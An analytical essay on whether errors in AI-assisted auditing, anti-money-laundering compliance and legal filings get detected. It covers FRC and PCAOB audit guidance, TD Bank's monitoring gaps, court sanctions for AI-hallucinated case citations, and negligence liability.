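The FRC's guidance of 16 November 2026 is about conflicts of interest. It is non-authoritative, so it explains how the existing ethical rules apply without adding new ones. Wraight reports that it covers auditors who pass AI-derived insights to a company and auditors who give the company access to the technology so it can produce its own.

The guidance describes four threats. A management threat arises if an auditor's insights lead the auditor to take part in running the company. A self-review threat arises when auditors have to judge work that their own firm contributed to. A familiarity threat arises because an auditor who regularly offers advice on unrelated subjects may look too close to management. The self-interest threat is greater when the insight comes from technology that the company lacks, since the auditor may seem to be demonstrating a product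 as a "basis for winning future work". *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) describes the guidance as a warning not to overhype AI to sell more services.

The guidance doesn't change ordinary audit work. Auditors can still report weaknesses in a company's controls, as auditing standards require, and they don't have to document a formal assessment of every insight. The FRC sees the risk in insights that come from work outside the audit. This seems sensible, because a stricter rule might discourage auditors from telling companies about real problems.

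Of the four threats, self-review comes closest to covering whether the company's and the auditor's errors are independent. If a company uses its auditor's tool to draft the loan-loss estimate, and the auditor tests the estimate with that tool, the auditor is partly checking its own work and will tend to repeat the same mistakes. But if the company and the auditor each buy the same model from the same developer, their errors overlap just as much, even though they have no relationship that the four threats obviously cover.

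The large accounting firms have another conflict of interest. They use AI in their audits, sell advice and software that help other companies adopt it, and have begun to offer assurance that AI systems work properly. Suppose a firm recommends an AI tool to one client, audits a second company that uses it, and is then paid to vouch for the tool. If its auditors discover that the tool misreads renewal options, reporting this would embarrass the consultants and raise doubts about the assurance. The firm's stake in the tool gives it a reason to stay quiet, even though no single client is pressing it for a favourable answer in the way Enron could press Andersen.

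Existing rules already limit what a firm can sell to the companies it audits. IESBA's *Technology Working Group Final Phase 2 Report* also lists business relationships among the technology matters relevant to the international ethics code for accountants, which IESBA writes. But in the example above, the consulting client and the audit client are different companies, so a rule about selling services to audit clients wouldn't cover the conflict.

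The firms can fairly reply that their experience with AI makes them competent to test it, and that a tester with no commercial interest in AI might not know where to look. Keeping auditors and consultants in separate teams would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because the same partners may share the profits from both.

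## Audit and compliance, where failed checks can stay hidden for years

A flaw shared by a company's AI and its auditor's AI would do more harm the longer it went unnoticed. People get better at checking when they find out which of their checks failed. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but an auditor who approves a false lease table may hear about it years later or never. Without prompt feedback, an audit firm could adopt a tool that misses more errors than its staff did and see no change in its results.

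### Why missed errors surface late

An audit failure usually comes to light because of some other event, such as the company running out of cash, an employee talking to a journalist, or a new finance director refusing to sign what the last one signed. Without such an event, a misstatement can disappear from the accounts undetected. A company that books next year's sales early to meet a target can hide the resulting gap the following year by doing the same again, and if business picks up, it can stop without anyone knowing.

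When Arthur Andersen collapsed, all its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard at what Andersen had approved. This gave economists a rare chance to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared the frauds that emerged at these companies with those at others, and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. The true share could also be lower, since the new auditors presumably missed some frauds too.

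Suppose a firm signs off on 1,000 audits a year and misses a serious fraud in ten of them. If a third of those frauds surface, the firm eventually learns of about three. If a new AI tool raises the number missed to 15, the firm learns of about five. The extra two could easily be due to chance, and by the time they surface the firm may have replaced the tool.

False alarms, by contrast, come to light at once. If a tool flags a legitimate payment, the client complains and staff lose time checking it. Because firms learn about false alarms sooner than missed problems, they have a reason to prefer tools that raise fewer warnings.

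Money laundering that a bank misses is even less likely to be discovered later. The launderer won't complain, the bank earns its fees, and the victims of the original crime don't know which bank handled the money. Even when a bank reports a suspicious customer, it often hears nothing back from the police.

### Where AI enters an audit

AI can now help at most stages of an audit. During planning, it can score accounts or transactions by risk to help the auditor decide where to look. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns that an auditor may treat such a tool's output as a conclusion when the firm meant it only to inform the auditor's judgement.

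An auditor can misunderstand an AI tool's output even when the tool works correctly. In one of the guidance's examples, a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises the relevant parts. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts, so never looks for other obligations that may belong in the accounts, such as a promise to clean up a site. Testing the tool wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the tool worked as intended.

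AI can also go through a company's whole ledger. Auditors look for fraud among journals, the entries that record transactions in the accounts, usually by filtering for warning signs such as an odd time or amount. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) describes an invented case in which the auditor of a listed retailer uses AI to score every journal by how unusual it looks. The audit firm keeps its older fixed rules alongside the AI, because the AI can miss incorrect entries that are common enough to look normal, such as sales posted to the wrong account every month.

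The audit team then follows up the journals with high scores. The tool flagged some of them because their amounts are uncommon for entries with that description, but the amounts turn out to be correct. The team realises that the similar entries the tool passed may therefore be the odd ones. It checks those too, and finds that the company had recorded the wrong description for genuine transactions. A hurried auditor would have cleared the flagged entries without checking the others.

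The case is invented, so it can't show how often real auditors are this careful, but it describes well the judgement still left to them. The team had to ask why the tool flagged an entry and then what the answer implied about entries it had not flagged, neither of which someone does by only working through the list of warnings.

AI also drafts the papers that record the audit. An executive at the software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that she wants to automate the first draft of much of this documentation while preserving human judgement. Inspectors rely heavily on these papers to judge an audit. A fluent draft could make thin work look thorough, which would weaken inspections as one of the few sources of feedback that auditors have.

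### The FRC's review of six firms

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest audit firms in Britain (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve the software their auditors use to assess risks and gather evidence. The firms answered the regulator's questions in 2024, before generative AI was used much in audits. Some used machine learning to pick out unusual transactions, but their generative tools were mostly productivity aids such as chatbots.

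The review calls the approval process "certification". Specialists in the firm's audit methods help decide how auditors should use a tool, and a central team tests it, for example by comparing its output with the expected output or by reviewing its code. Firms often pilot a tool before releasing it widely, and some start with lower-risk audits. All six firms had such a process, though some had not set it out in a formal policy.

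Only two firms explicitly recorded a tool's limitations when they certified it, while the others said they covered these in training and guidance. Some firms had never formally certified certain older tools. Some also exempted tools that only a few teams used and left those teams to assess them.

Firms typically recertified a tool only when it changed, and they generally relied on its owner to notice when a change required recertification. One firm allowed at most three years between certifications. That limit is a useful safeguard for ordinary software, but an LLM supplier may update its model many times in that period.

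The firms acknowledged that their existing processes might not address the extra risks of AI, and said they were planning changes. The FRC urged them to make the changes as soon as possible, because auditors were already using AI tools.

Once tools were in use, the firms generally monitored only the more widely used ones, mainly by counting how many teams used each, typically for licensing. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. The FRC understood that firms wanted to develop such measurement, and that their investigations into the causes of poor audits sometimes identified the use of tools.

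This finding is a little less damning than it sounds, because the firms did test whether their tools worked, and quality is hard to measure when so many failures stay hidden. But a tool that passes its tests can still make an audit worse if staff misread its output or stop looking beyond it. Investigating poor audits won't reveal much of this either, because investigations start only after someone has found a failure.

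Firms could have learned something about a tool's effect without waiting for scandals, for instance by introducing it on a random half of suitable audits and comparing how many misstatements the teams found in each half.

### The FRC's guidance and inspections in 2026

The FRC published its guidance on generative and agentic AI on 30 March 2026. It describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator in the world (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026).

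The guidance allows the level of human review to vary by tool. Lighter review may be appropriate if a tool has done consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it properly. A tool's output may need more review if auditors write their own prompts, because central tests then reveal less about what the tool will do. The FRC also accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from an AI tool if the overall risk of missing a material misstatement is still lower than with other methods.

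This is sensible in principle, but a firm can apply the rule only if it knows how often the AI procedure fails and how often the old one did. The 2025 review gave little sign that firms had these figures. Without them, it is hard to tell whether lighter review is a reasonable response to a good tool or just a way to save money.

The guidance mentions that AI could erode human expertise over time, but it treats this as a risk to the organisation and leaves it aside to focus on the quality of individual audits. That limit is reasonable for technical guidance, but an auditor's ability to review future work depends partly on the practice they get in current audits.

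By July, generative AI had moved closer to the central work of an audit. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that some firms were using it to carry out audit procedures and write documentation. Inspectors still saw little of it in the audits they examined, although automated transaction scoring and evidence matching were increasingly common. The FRC also plans to review how the largest firms govern and monitor generative AI.

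Inspections give auditors feedback much sooner than scandals do. An inspector doesn't have to wait to learn whether the accounts were wrong before criticising an auditor for accepting a weak explanation. In the 2025/26 cycle, the FRC inspected 116 audits and judged that 79% were good or needed only limited improvement, the same share as the year before. The number needing significant improvement fell from ten to three. The head of the Centre for Public Interest Audit called this "consolidation" rather than faster improvement (Umesh, 2026, *FRC’s latest audit quality review suggests consolidation, says CPIA*).

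These results can't show whether generative AI helps, because few of the inspected audits used it. They can serve as a baseline for later years if inspectors record which audits used AI and for what.

### The American position

American auditors' professional body, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), published a practice aid on AI in October 2026. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that one part covers companies that use AI in their financial reporting and the other covers auditors who use it in their own work. Under the guidance, auditors should find out early how far a company relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business. The partner in charge of an audit should understand the tools, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them correctly.

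The AICPA's chief auditor stressed that the auditor remains responsible for the opinion, but that doesn't explain how anyone would find a mistake. The AICPA plans to add more on how to evaluate evidence when a company has used AI. This is probably the harder part, because an auditor may understand their own firm's tool quite well and know almost nothing about the one that produced the client's loan-loss estimate.

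The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of companies listed in the United States. Existing standards still largely govern how auditors use AI, according to CalCPA, the professional body for California's accountants. *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, a May 2026 Bloomberg Law article, describes dozens of letters urging the board to put AI near the top of its agenda. The board updated its agendas that autumn after its first public consultation on them (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

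The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job and will make accounting stronger (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). In a speech in autumn 2025, a PCAOB speaker had already warned that the board must not be the outlier that discouraged useful technology (PCAOB, 2025).

QC 1000, a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work, takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026). It requires firms to evaluate their quality controls every year, which could prompt them to measure how AI affects their audits. But they would first have to decide what to measure, and it's hard to show that AI has improved audit quality without agreeing what audit quality is. In late 2025 George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, named defining audit quality as one of his three main concerns (*A fireside chat with the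 PCAOB's George Botic*, Accounting Today).

### How AI enters compliance work

For decades, banks have used software to look for money laundering. A typical system applies fixed rules, such as flagging several cash deposits just below the amount the bank must report. Each match produces an alert, and an analyst decides whether the activity has an innocent explanation. It usually does, so a large bank can spend a lot of money examining customers who have done nothing wrong.

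AI can rank these alerts, close the least suspicious ones or draft the analyst's explanation. It can help decide whether a new customer is the same person as someone with a similar name on a sanctions list. An LLM can also compare a new regulation with a company's policies and list what needs to change. People generally still decide whether to report a customer to the authorities or close an account, but the AI influences which cases they see and what they read first.

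An alert that AI wrongly closes leaves even less trace than a missed misstatement. A bank can look for such mistakes by having analysts re-examine a random sample of closed alerts without telling them what the AI decided. It can also sample transactions that never triggered an alert. Both tests take a lot of analysts' time because almost everything in the sample will be legitimate.

TD Bank's failure shows why the second test matters. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty in the United States to charges including conspiracy to commit money laundering, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the US Department of Justice, its automated system did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

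The bank had left whole types of payment, including most cheques, out of its monitoring. These payments produced no alerts, so an analyst who reviewed every alert perfectly would still have missed the suspicious ones. AI did not cause this failure, but an AI tool that ranked the alerts would have missed the same payments, and the bank might have reported excellent accuracy for it.

The failure was also partly visible, since the bank's regulators and internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring while executives kept a tight limit on the budget. Feedback improves a check only if someone pays for the repair. Supporters of AI can fairly point out that if AI had made monitoring cheaper, the gap would have been harder to excuse.

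US financial regulators have mostly told firms that existing duties still apply when they use AI. In 2024 FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, reminded them that its rules cover generative AI as they do other technology. A firm that relies on AI to supervise its staff is therefore still responsible for supervising them adequately.

Regulators have also tried to make it safer for banks to look for their own mistakes. In December 2018 five US agencies issued a joint statement encouraging banks to try new methods against money laundering, including AI. They said an unsuccessful pilot should not in itself draw criticism, and they would not automatically treat a bank's existing system as deficient if AI found suspicious activity that the system had missed. That assurance is valuable because a bank may avoid trying a better tool if it fears punishment for what the tool might find.

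A company that stores other firms' data may hire an outside accountant to write a SOC report on its security controls, which it then shows to customers. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants warn that a push for high-volume SOC work, with promises of "fast and easy" reports, may reduce quality and objectivity. Customers have little way to tell a careful report from a careless one until the company suffers a breach, which may not happen for years even if its controls are poor.

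### Whether testing everything finds more

The best argument for AI in these fields is that people never looked at most of the evidence. Suppose ten of a ledger's 100,000 entries are fraudulent. A random sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. If an AI tool scores every entry and flags 500, including six of the fraudulent ones, the auditors have a much better chance of finding the fraud.

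The comparison is somewhat unfair to the old method, because auditors already filter journals for warning signs. Auditors also have to recognise the fraud when they see it. If six of 500 flagged entries are fraudulent, more than 98% of the warnings are false alarms, so the team may get used to clearing them.

Testing every item usually means testing each one less thoroughly. The FRC notes that an AI procedure may cover every item but give less conclusive evidence about each one than traditional detailed testing. A tool may show that a payment looks like thousands of others, while an auditor who contacts the supplier can learn whether it exists. Testing every entry in a ledger also won't reveal a debt that the company left out. Enron hid much of its debt, so testing every entry it recorded might not have helped much.

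The FRC's inspections also suggest that many weaknesses in audits have little to do with sample size. The table shows what share of the inspections covering each area found a weakness there.

| Area of the audit | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether long-term assets have lost value (impairment) | 47% | 49% |
| Revenue | 19% | 24% |
| Value of investments, property and financial assets | 33% | 29% |
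| Provisions, including expected loan losses | 50% | 30% |
| Inventory | 48% | 26% |
| Ethics and independence | 53% | 36% |

For impairment, the FRC most often criticised how auditors evaluated and challenged management's key assumptions. If an auditor accepts an optimistic forecast for a struggling chain of shops, a tool that reads every till receipt won't correct that mistake. AI might help by comparing the forecast with past results or suggesting awkward questions, but someone still has to put those questions to management and reject a bad answer. Auditors may also discount evidence against management when it comes from AI, as Commerford and colleagues found in an experiment.

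Some evidence suggests that AI has made audits better as well as faster. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used employees' CVs to estimate how much 36 large audit firms had invested in AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's recent investment was associated with a 5% fall in the likelihood that a client would later have to restate its accounts. It was also associated with slightly lower audit fees and, after a few years, fewer accounting staff.

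That result is encouraging, but it predates the use of LLMs in audits, and the firms that invested most may have been improving in other ways. Restatements are also an imperfect measure of audit quality because they include only the errors that someone found. A tool could reduce restatements either by helping auditors correct errors before publication or by leaving those errors undiscovered.

Parallel trials such as KPMG's avoid part of this problem, because the firm can compare what its staff and the AI each found in the same accounts without waiting for a scandal. KPMG's remark that its AI asked better questions is promising, but it would be more useful to know how many misstatements only the AI found and how many only the staff found. Those figures would still leave out any misstatements that both missed, unless the firm had planted some in the accounts beforehand.

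## Courts, where false citations are often caught

A lawyer who cites an invented court case may hear about it within weeks, but an auditor who approves an invented sale may never hear about it. The lawyer's brief, the written argument filed with the court, goes to an opponent who gains by discrediting it and a judge who has to rule on it. Each citation refers to a published decision that either of them can look up in about a minute, whereas investors can't look up a company's leases.

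The last premise of the pessimistic argument is that no outside check catches the errors professionals let through. Courts are the most likely exception.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case was an injury claim against the airline Avianca. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions that deal with false AI content. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned these, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and handed in copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

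In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found they had acted in bad faith, mainly because they made misleading statements after others pointed out the problem, and faulted them for failing as gatekeepers.

### How an invented case reaches a judge

An Oregon appeal shows how many people can miss a fake citation before a judge sees it. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases breaks down how errors occurred* gives the lawyer's account. His office had a policy against using AI for drafting or research, but it used AI to outline the arguments for a brief. His staff then searched Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of case law, and found few cases to support the outline. The lack of support should have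 been a warning that the arguments might be wrong.

Instead, the staff turned to ordinary search engines. They found what looked like genuine legal analysis of an Oregon case but was probably an AI-generated summary, and copied its citations and some of its wording into the brief. They could have checked those citations in the databases they had just been using, and the lawyer could have checked them before he signed. The other side also had a chance to check them when it answered the brief.

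The fakes were discovered only when the judges were preparing for oral argument, according to extracts from the court's opinion published on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The presiding judge asked the lawyer about them at the start of the hearing, and the court later fined him $10,000. The judges accepted his account only to set the penalty, so its details may be incomplete.

The office's ban on AI research did not help, because the staff apparently didn't realise they were reading AI output. Something similar seems to have happened in England, where a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search. A rule that someone must look up every citation would have caught both errors, whatever tool produced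 them.

### Penalties since Mata

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, decided in Oregon's federal court in December 2025, was a family dispute over a winery. Over five months, the plaintiff's lawyers filed three briefs containing 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). After the problem came up, they deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law the cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The judge ended the client's claims for $12 million, and the fines and legal fees came to about $110,000.

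The client's lead lawyer was from California and needed a local lawyer to appear with him. The local lawyer argued that he had not helped write the briefs and did not know that the court's rules required him to review them, according to Oregon Catalyst's *More AI Hallucinations in an Oregon Court*. His role existed partly to provide a second check, so this is a good example of nominal review.

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, explained more fully why it punished lawyers. *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026) concerned three appeals arising from an incident at a city's fireworks show. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in the appellants' briefs, not counting possible typing errors. The city had suggested in a footnote to its brief that the citations were fake, and the judges ended up checking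 every one.

The court ordered the two lawyers to say who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. They refused and called the order void, so nobody established that AI had produced the false citations. The court fined them $15,000 each and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs. It also sent the matter to its chief judge for possible discipline. Both lawyers had been in trouble for dishonesty before, and one was serving a five-year suspension from the trial court, so they are not typical of lawyers who trust a chatbot too much.

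In June 2025 the English High Court dealt with two cases together in a judgment usually called *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council, and the council's lawyers could not find them. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, although lawyers are supposed to check what clients tell them.

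The High Court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It warned that penalties for citing fake cases range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It also said issuing guidance was not enough, and the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers had to make sure lawyers followed it.

### What the case count can show

By late November 2026, Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, by Hicks (2026) of the non-profit Free Law Project, reports more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers.

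Vaquill counted the American entries on 12 October. Of 1,492 cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

These figures cover only detected cases, so they omit fakes that nobody noticed. A case normally enters the database when a court finds or implies that someone relied on false AI content, and discusses it in more than a passing remark. Charlotin also includes some cases where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The court's response can be a warning or a demand for an explanation as well as a fine.

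Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers have written with AI, either. If courts record 500 bad briefs in a year, those could be half of 1,000 bad briefs filed or a twentieth of 10,000. The database would look the same in both cases, although the outer check would be working far better in the first. The database also covers the United States best, because American court records are easier to get, so its large share of American cases doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless.

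The British figures have the same limits. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker had reached 100 cases by October, but it includes suspected cases and covers the whole United Kingdom (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

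Charlotin himself does not think the number is large. That seems right relative to all the cases courts handle, but the number is little help in estimating how often AI-assisted briefs go wrong.

### Opponents who did not look

An opponent has a strong motive to expose a fake case that could make it lose, but much less reason to read every citation if it expects to win anyway. Several of the failures fit this pattern.

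In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 for fabricated citations in a frivolous appeal. It refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers apparently hadn't noticed the fakes until the court pointed them out. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes similar criticisms since then. A Minnesota court complained in *Nuvola v. Wright* that it should not be "the last line of defense" against fictional cases, though it did not punish the lawyer who had missed them.

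In the New York case *Landberg v. City of New York*, a woman who had tripped on a loose brick sued the city and a landowner, and both won in the trial court. Both could have checked her brief on appeal, but it was the judges, while preparing for the appeal, who noticed that it cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented ten real ones. The city's lawyer explained that she had read the whole brief but focused on the part about the city, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. Each defendant may have relied on the other to check the rest, which is a risk whenever two people share responsibility for a check.

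In a Californian dispute over custody of a dog, two invented cases ended up in a court order. One lawyer cited them in a letter. The opposing lawyer didn't notice they were fake and copied them into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. The second lawyer's client then appealed on the ground that the judge had relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that this was an error, but held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order.

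American lawyers have to report serious misconduct they know about, but UIC Law Library notes that they have no general duty to investigate everything an opponent files. One member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee told ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope". That concern has some merit, because checking costs money and the careful lawyer's client usually pays. It seems fair to expect lawyers to look up the main cases behind an opponent's argument, since they can't answer it properly without reading them, but it is harder to justify expecting them to check every routine citation.

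Sometimes neither side is a reliable check. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a contract dispute in Mississippi, the judge could not find authorities that both sides had cited. The court raised the matter on its own initiative and ordered all four lawyers to explain themselves. The two lead lawyers, both from out of state, admitted using AI without verifying its output. Their local colleagues had signed the filings without reviewing them, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*.

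In June 2026 the judge removed all four from the case and fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each. She also barred the two lead lawyers from her district for two years, the law firm Steptoe reports. Court procedure relies on the independence that comes from opposing interests, but both sides had trusted AI in the same way, so the judge's own reading was the only check left.

### When the judge's ruling contains the error

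In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers told him by letter that his opinion contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of real cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The state's lawyers asked him to clarify his order, which named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that the law does not contain.

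Senator Charles Grassley published the judges' explanations that October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with the draft. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review was complete.

Neals put his previously unwritten ban on AI into writing. Wingate began requiring a second independent review of every draft, with copies of the cited cases attached. Wingate's change is probably more useful, because a ban works only if staff obey it, while a reviewer can easily see that a copy is missing. The office that administers the federal courts had also told judges in interim guidance to verify AI output and not to delegate their decisions to it.

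In both cases, the side that had lost found the errors. The winners had less reason to check a favourable ruling line by line. A false statement of law in a ruling can also do more damage than one in a brief, because lawyers in other cases may cite it as authority.

### Whether sanctions deter

The judges in *Whiting* chose a $15,000 fine partly because, given the steady stream of similar cases, they thought smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate". But smaller fines may have helped even if the number of cases rose, because the number of lawyers using AI may have risen faster. If the number of lawyers using AI for briefs doubles while the number of fake-citation cases rises by half, the average user's chance of being in such a case falls by a quarter.

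The quarterly count has recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Delays in adding cases could explain part of the fall. Charlotin's total rose by 150 between 10 October and late November, but only 117 of all his cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the added cases were older. The latest figures will probably rise as he finds more.

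Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Lawyers' fear of sanctions could also explain it, or judges could have stopped writing about every false citation. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help to separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. Both groups benefit from better models, but only lawyers can lose a licence, so a faster decline among lawyers would suggest that discipline works.

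Fines alone give lawyers little incentive to check citations. By Vaquill's count, only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers had a dollar figure above $1, and the median was $3,000. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI-assisted brief in 50 contains a fake case, that courts notice half of them, and that a lawyer who is caught has a one-in-four chance of paying $3,000. The expected fine is then $7.50 per brief, which is too little to persuade a lawyer who cared only about fines to spend three hours reading cases.

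Lawyers also care about their reputations. A published opinion that names a lawyer can do far more harm than the fine, particularly when clients can find it online. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 entries recorded a professional sanction. Some lawyers may also face claims for damages or trouble with their insurer.

Punishment still depends heavily on the judge. In one bankruptcy appeal, the majority of a Seventh Circuit panel reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. In June 2026, another panel of the same court fined a lawyer $5,000, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

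Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been honest about what happened. This encourages lawyers to own up early, which limits the damage. But it also means that lawyers who own up face a lighter penalty for failing to read the cases, so it probably deters lying more than carelessness.

Courts and professional bodies have also tried to set out what lawyers must verify. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI requires law firm managers to set clear policies, but allows the amount of checking to depend on the tool and the task. At least one American state specifically requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify their use of AI but decided against it. That decision is defensible, because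 lawyers are already responsible for the filings they sign, and those who don't read their briefs before signing may well treat a certificate the same way.

### What a citation check misses

Looking up a case confirms only that it exists. The Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Fabricated citations still rank first among error types in Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which runs to December 2025, but they are also the easiest to detect, so the ranking may partly reflect what courts notice.

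One false citation in *Whiting* used the name of a real case. The brief cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* for the claim that people representing themselves are exempt from a particular penalty. The court had decided a case with that name, but the volume and page were wrong, and the judges had upheld that very penalty. A hurried reader who searched for the name would have found a real case and might not have checked further.

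Correcting a brief's citations doesn't necessarily correct its account of the law. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise it without verifying the citations, and filed a new version the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The defendants caught this too, but only because they read the decisions.

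Courts are beginning to treat these errors as seriously as invented cases. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority Produced by AI* defines fabricated authority to include a proposition with no reasonable connection to the case cited for it. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), also in Oregon, the court struck a brief that attributed false quotations and propositions to real cases. It also refused to let the appellant file a substantially rewritten version, because the other side would have had to answer a new brief.

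Misdescribing a real case is often a matter of degree, though. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* notes that lawyers stretched precedents long before AI, and a judge may struggle to tell a hallucination from ordinary advocacy. That makes such errors harder to find and to punish.

A brief with accurate citations can still be bad. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. An automated citation check can catch an invented case and perhaps an overturned one, but spotting a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client's case. The opponent will often notice the concession too, but has good reason to accept it without comment.

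Omitted cases are even harder to catch, because there is no citation to look up. American professional rules generally require lawyers to tell the court about directly adverse decisions from the controlling jurisdiction, but only those they know about. If an AI tool leaves out such a case, a lawyer who does no other research might not violate the rule. The opposing lawyer should find the case, since it helps their side, but may also miss it if they rely on a similar tool.

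Evidence can be false without containing any citations. Bot Mutiny reports that in an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but left the attacker's four-year sentence in place. Checking case law could not have shown whether the statement reflected what the mother felt.

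Most of what lawyers approve never comes before a judge. When a lawyer uses AI to review a contract, the other side's lawyer may notice a mistake but leave it uncorrected because it helps their own client. If the AI overlooks a clause that lets a supplier double its prices, the client may find out only when the supplier uses it, perhaps years after the lawyer approved the deal.

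## Who pays when AI-assisted professional work is wrong

If a lawyer's AI tool misses a clause that lets a supplier double its prices, and the supplier then does so, the client can sue the lawyer. Patients can sue doctors, and companies can sue their auditors. The fifth premise of the pessimistic argument is that the threat of being sued fails to make professionals careful again. The threat works only if professionals who check the AI's output can expect to be better off than those who don't.

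### What a negligence claim has to prove

Most of these claims allege negligence, which means causing harm by taking less care than the law requires. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that patients in both the United States and Germany must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. The size of the loss then determines how much they can recover, and AI can complicate every part of such a claim.

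To sue for negligence, a person must have been owed a duty of care. Doctors owe this duty to their patients, but auditors don't owe it to everyone who relies on their opinion. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors generally owe no duty to investors who read the accounts and then buy shares. The company can still sue. The law is mostly unsettled on whether an AI developer owes a duty to a patient or investor it has never dealt with.

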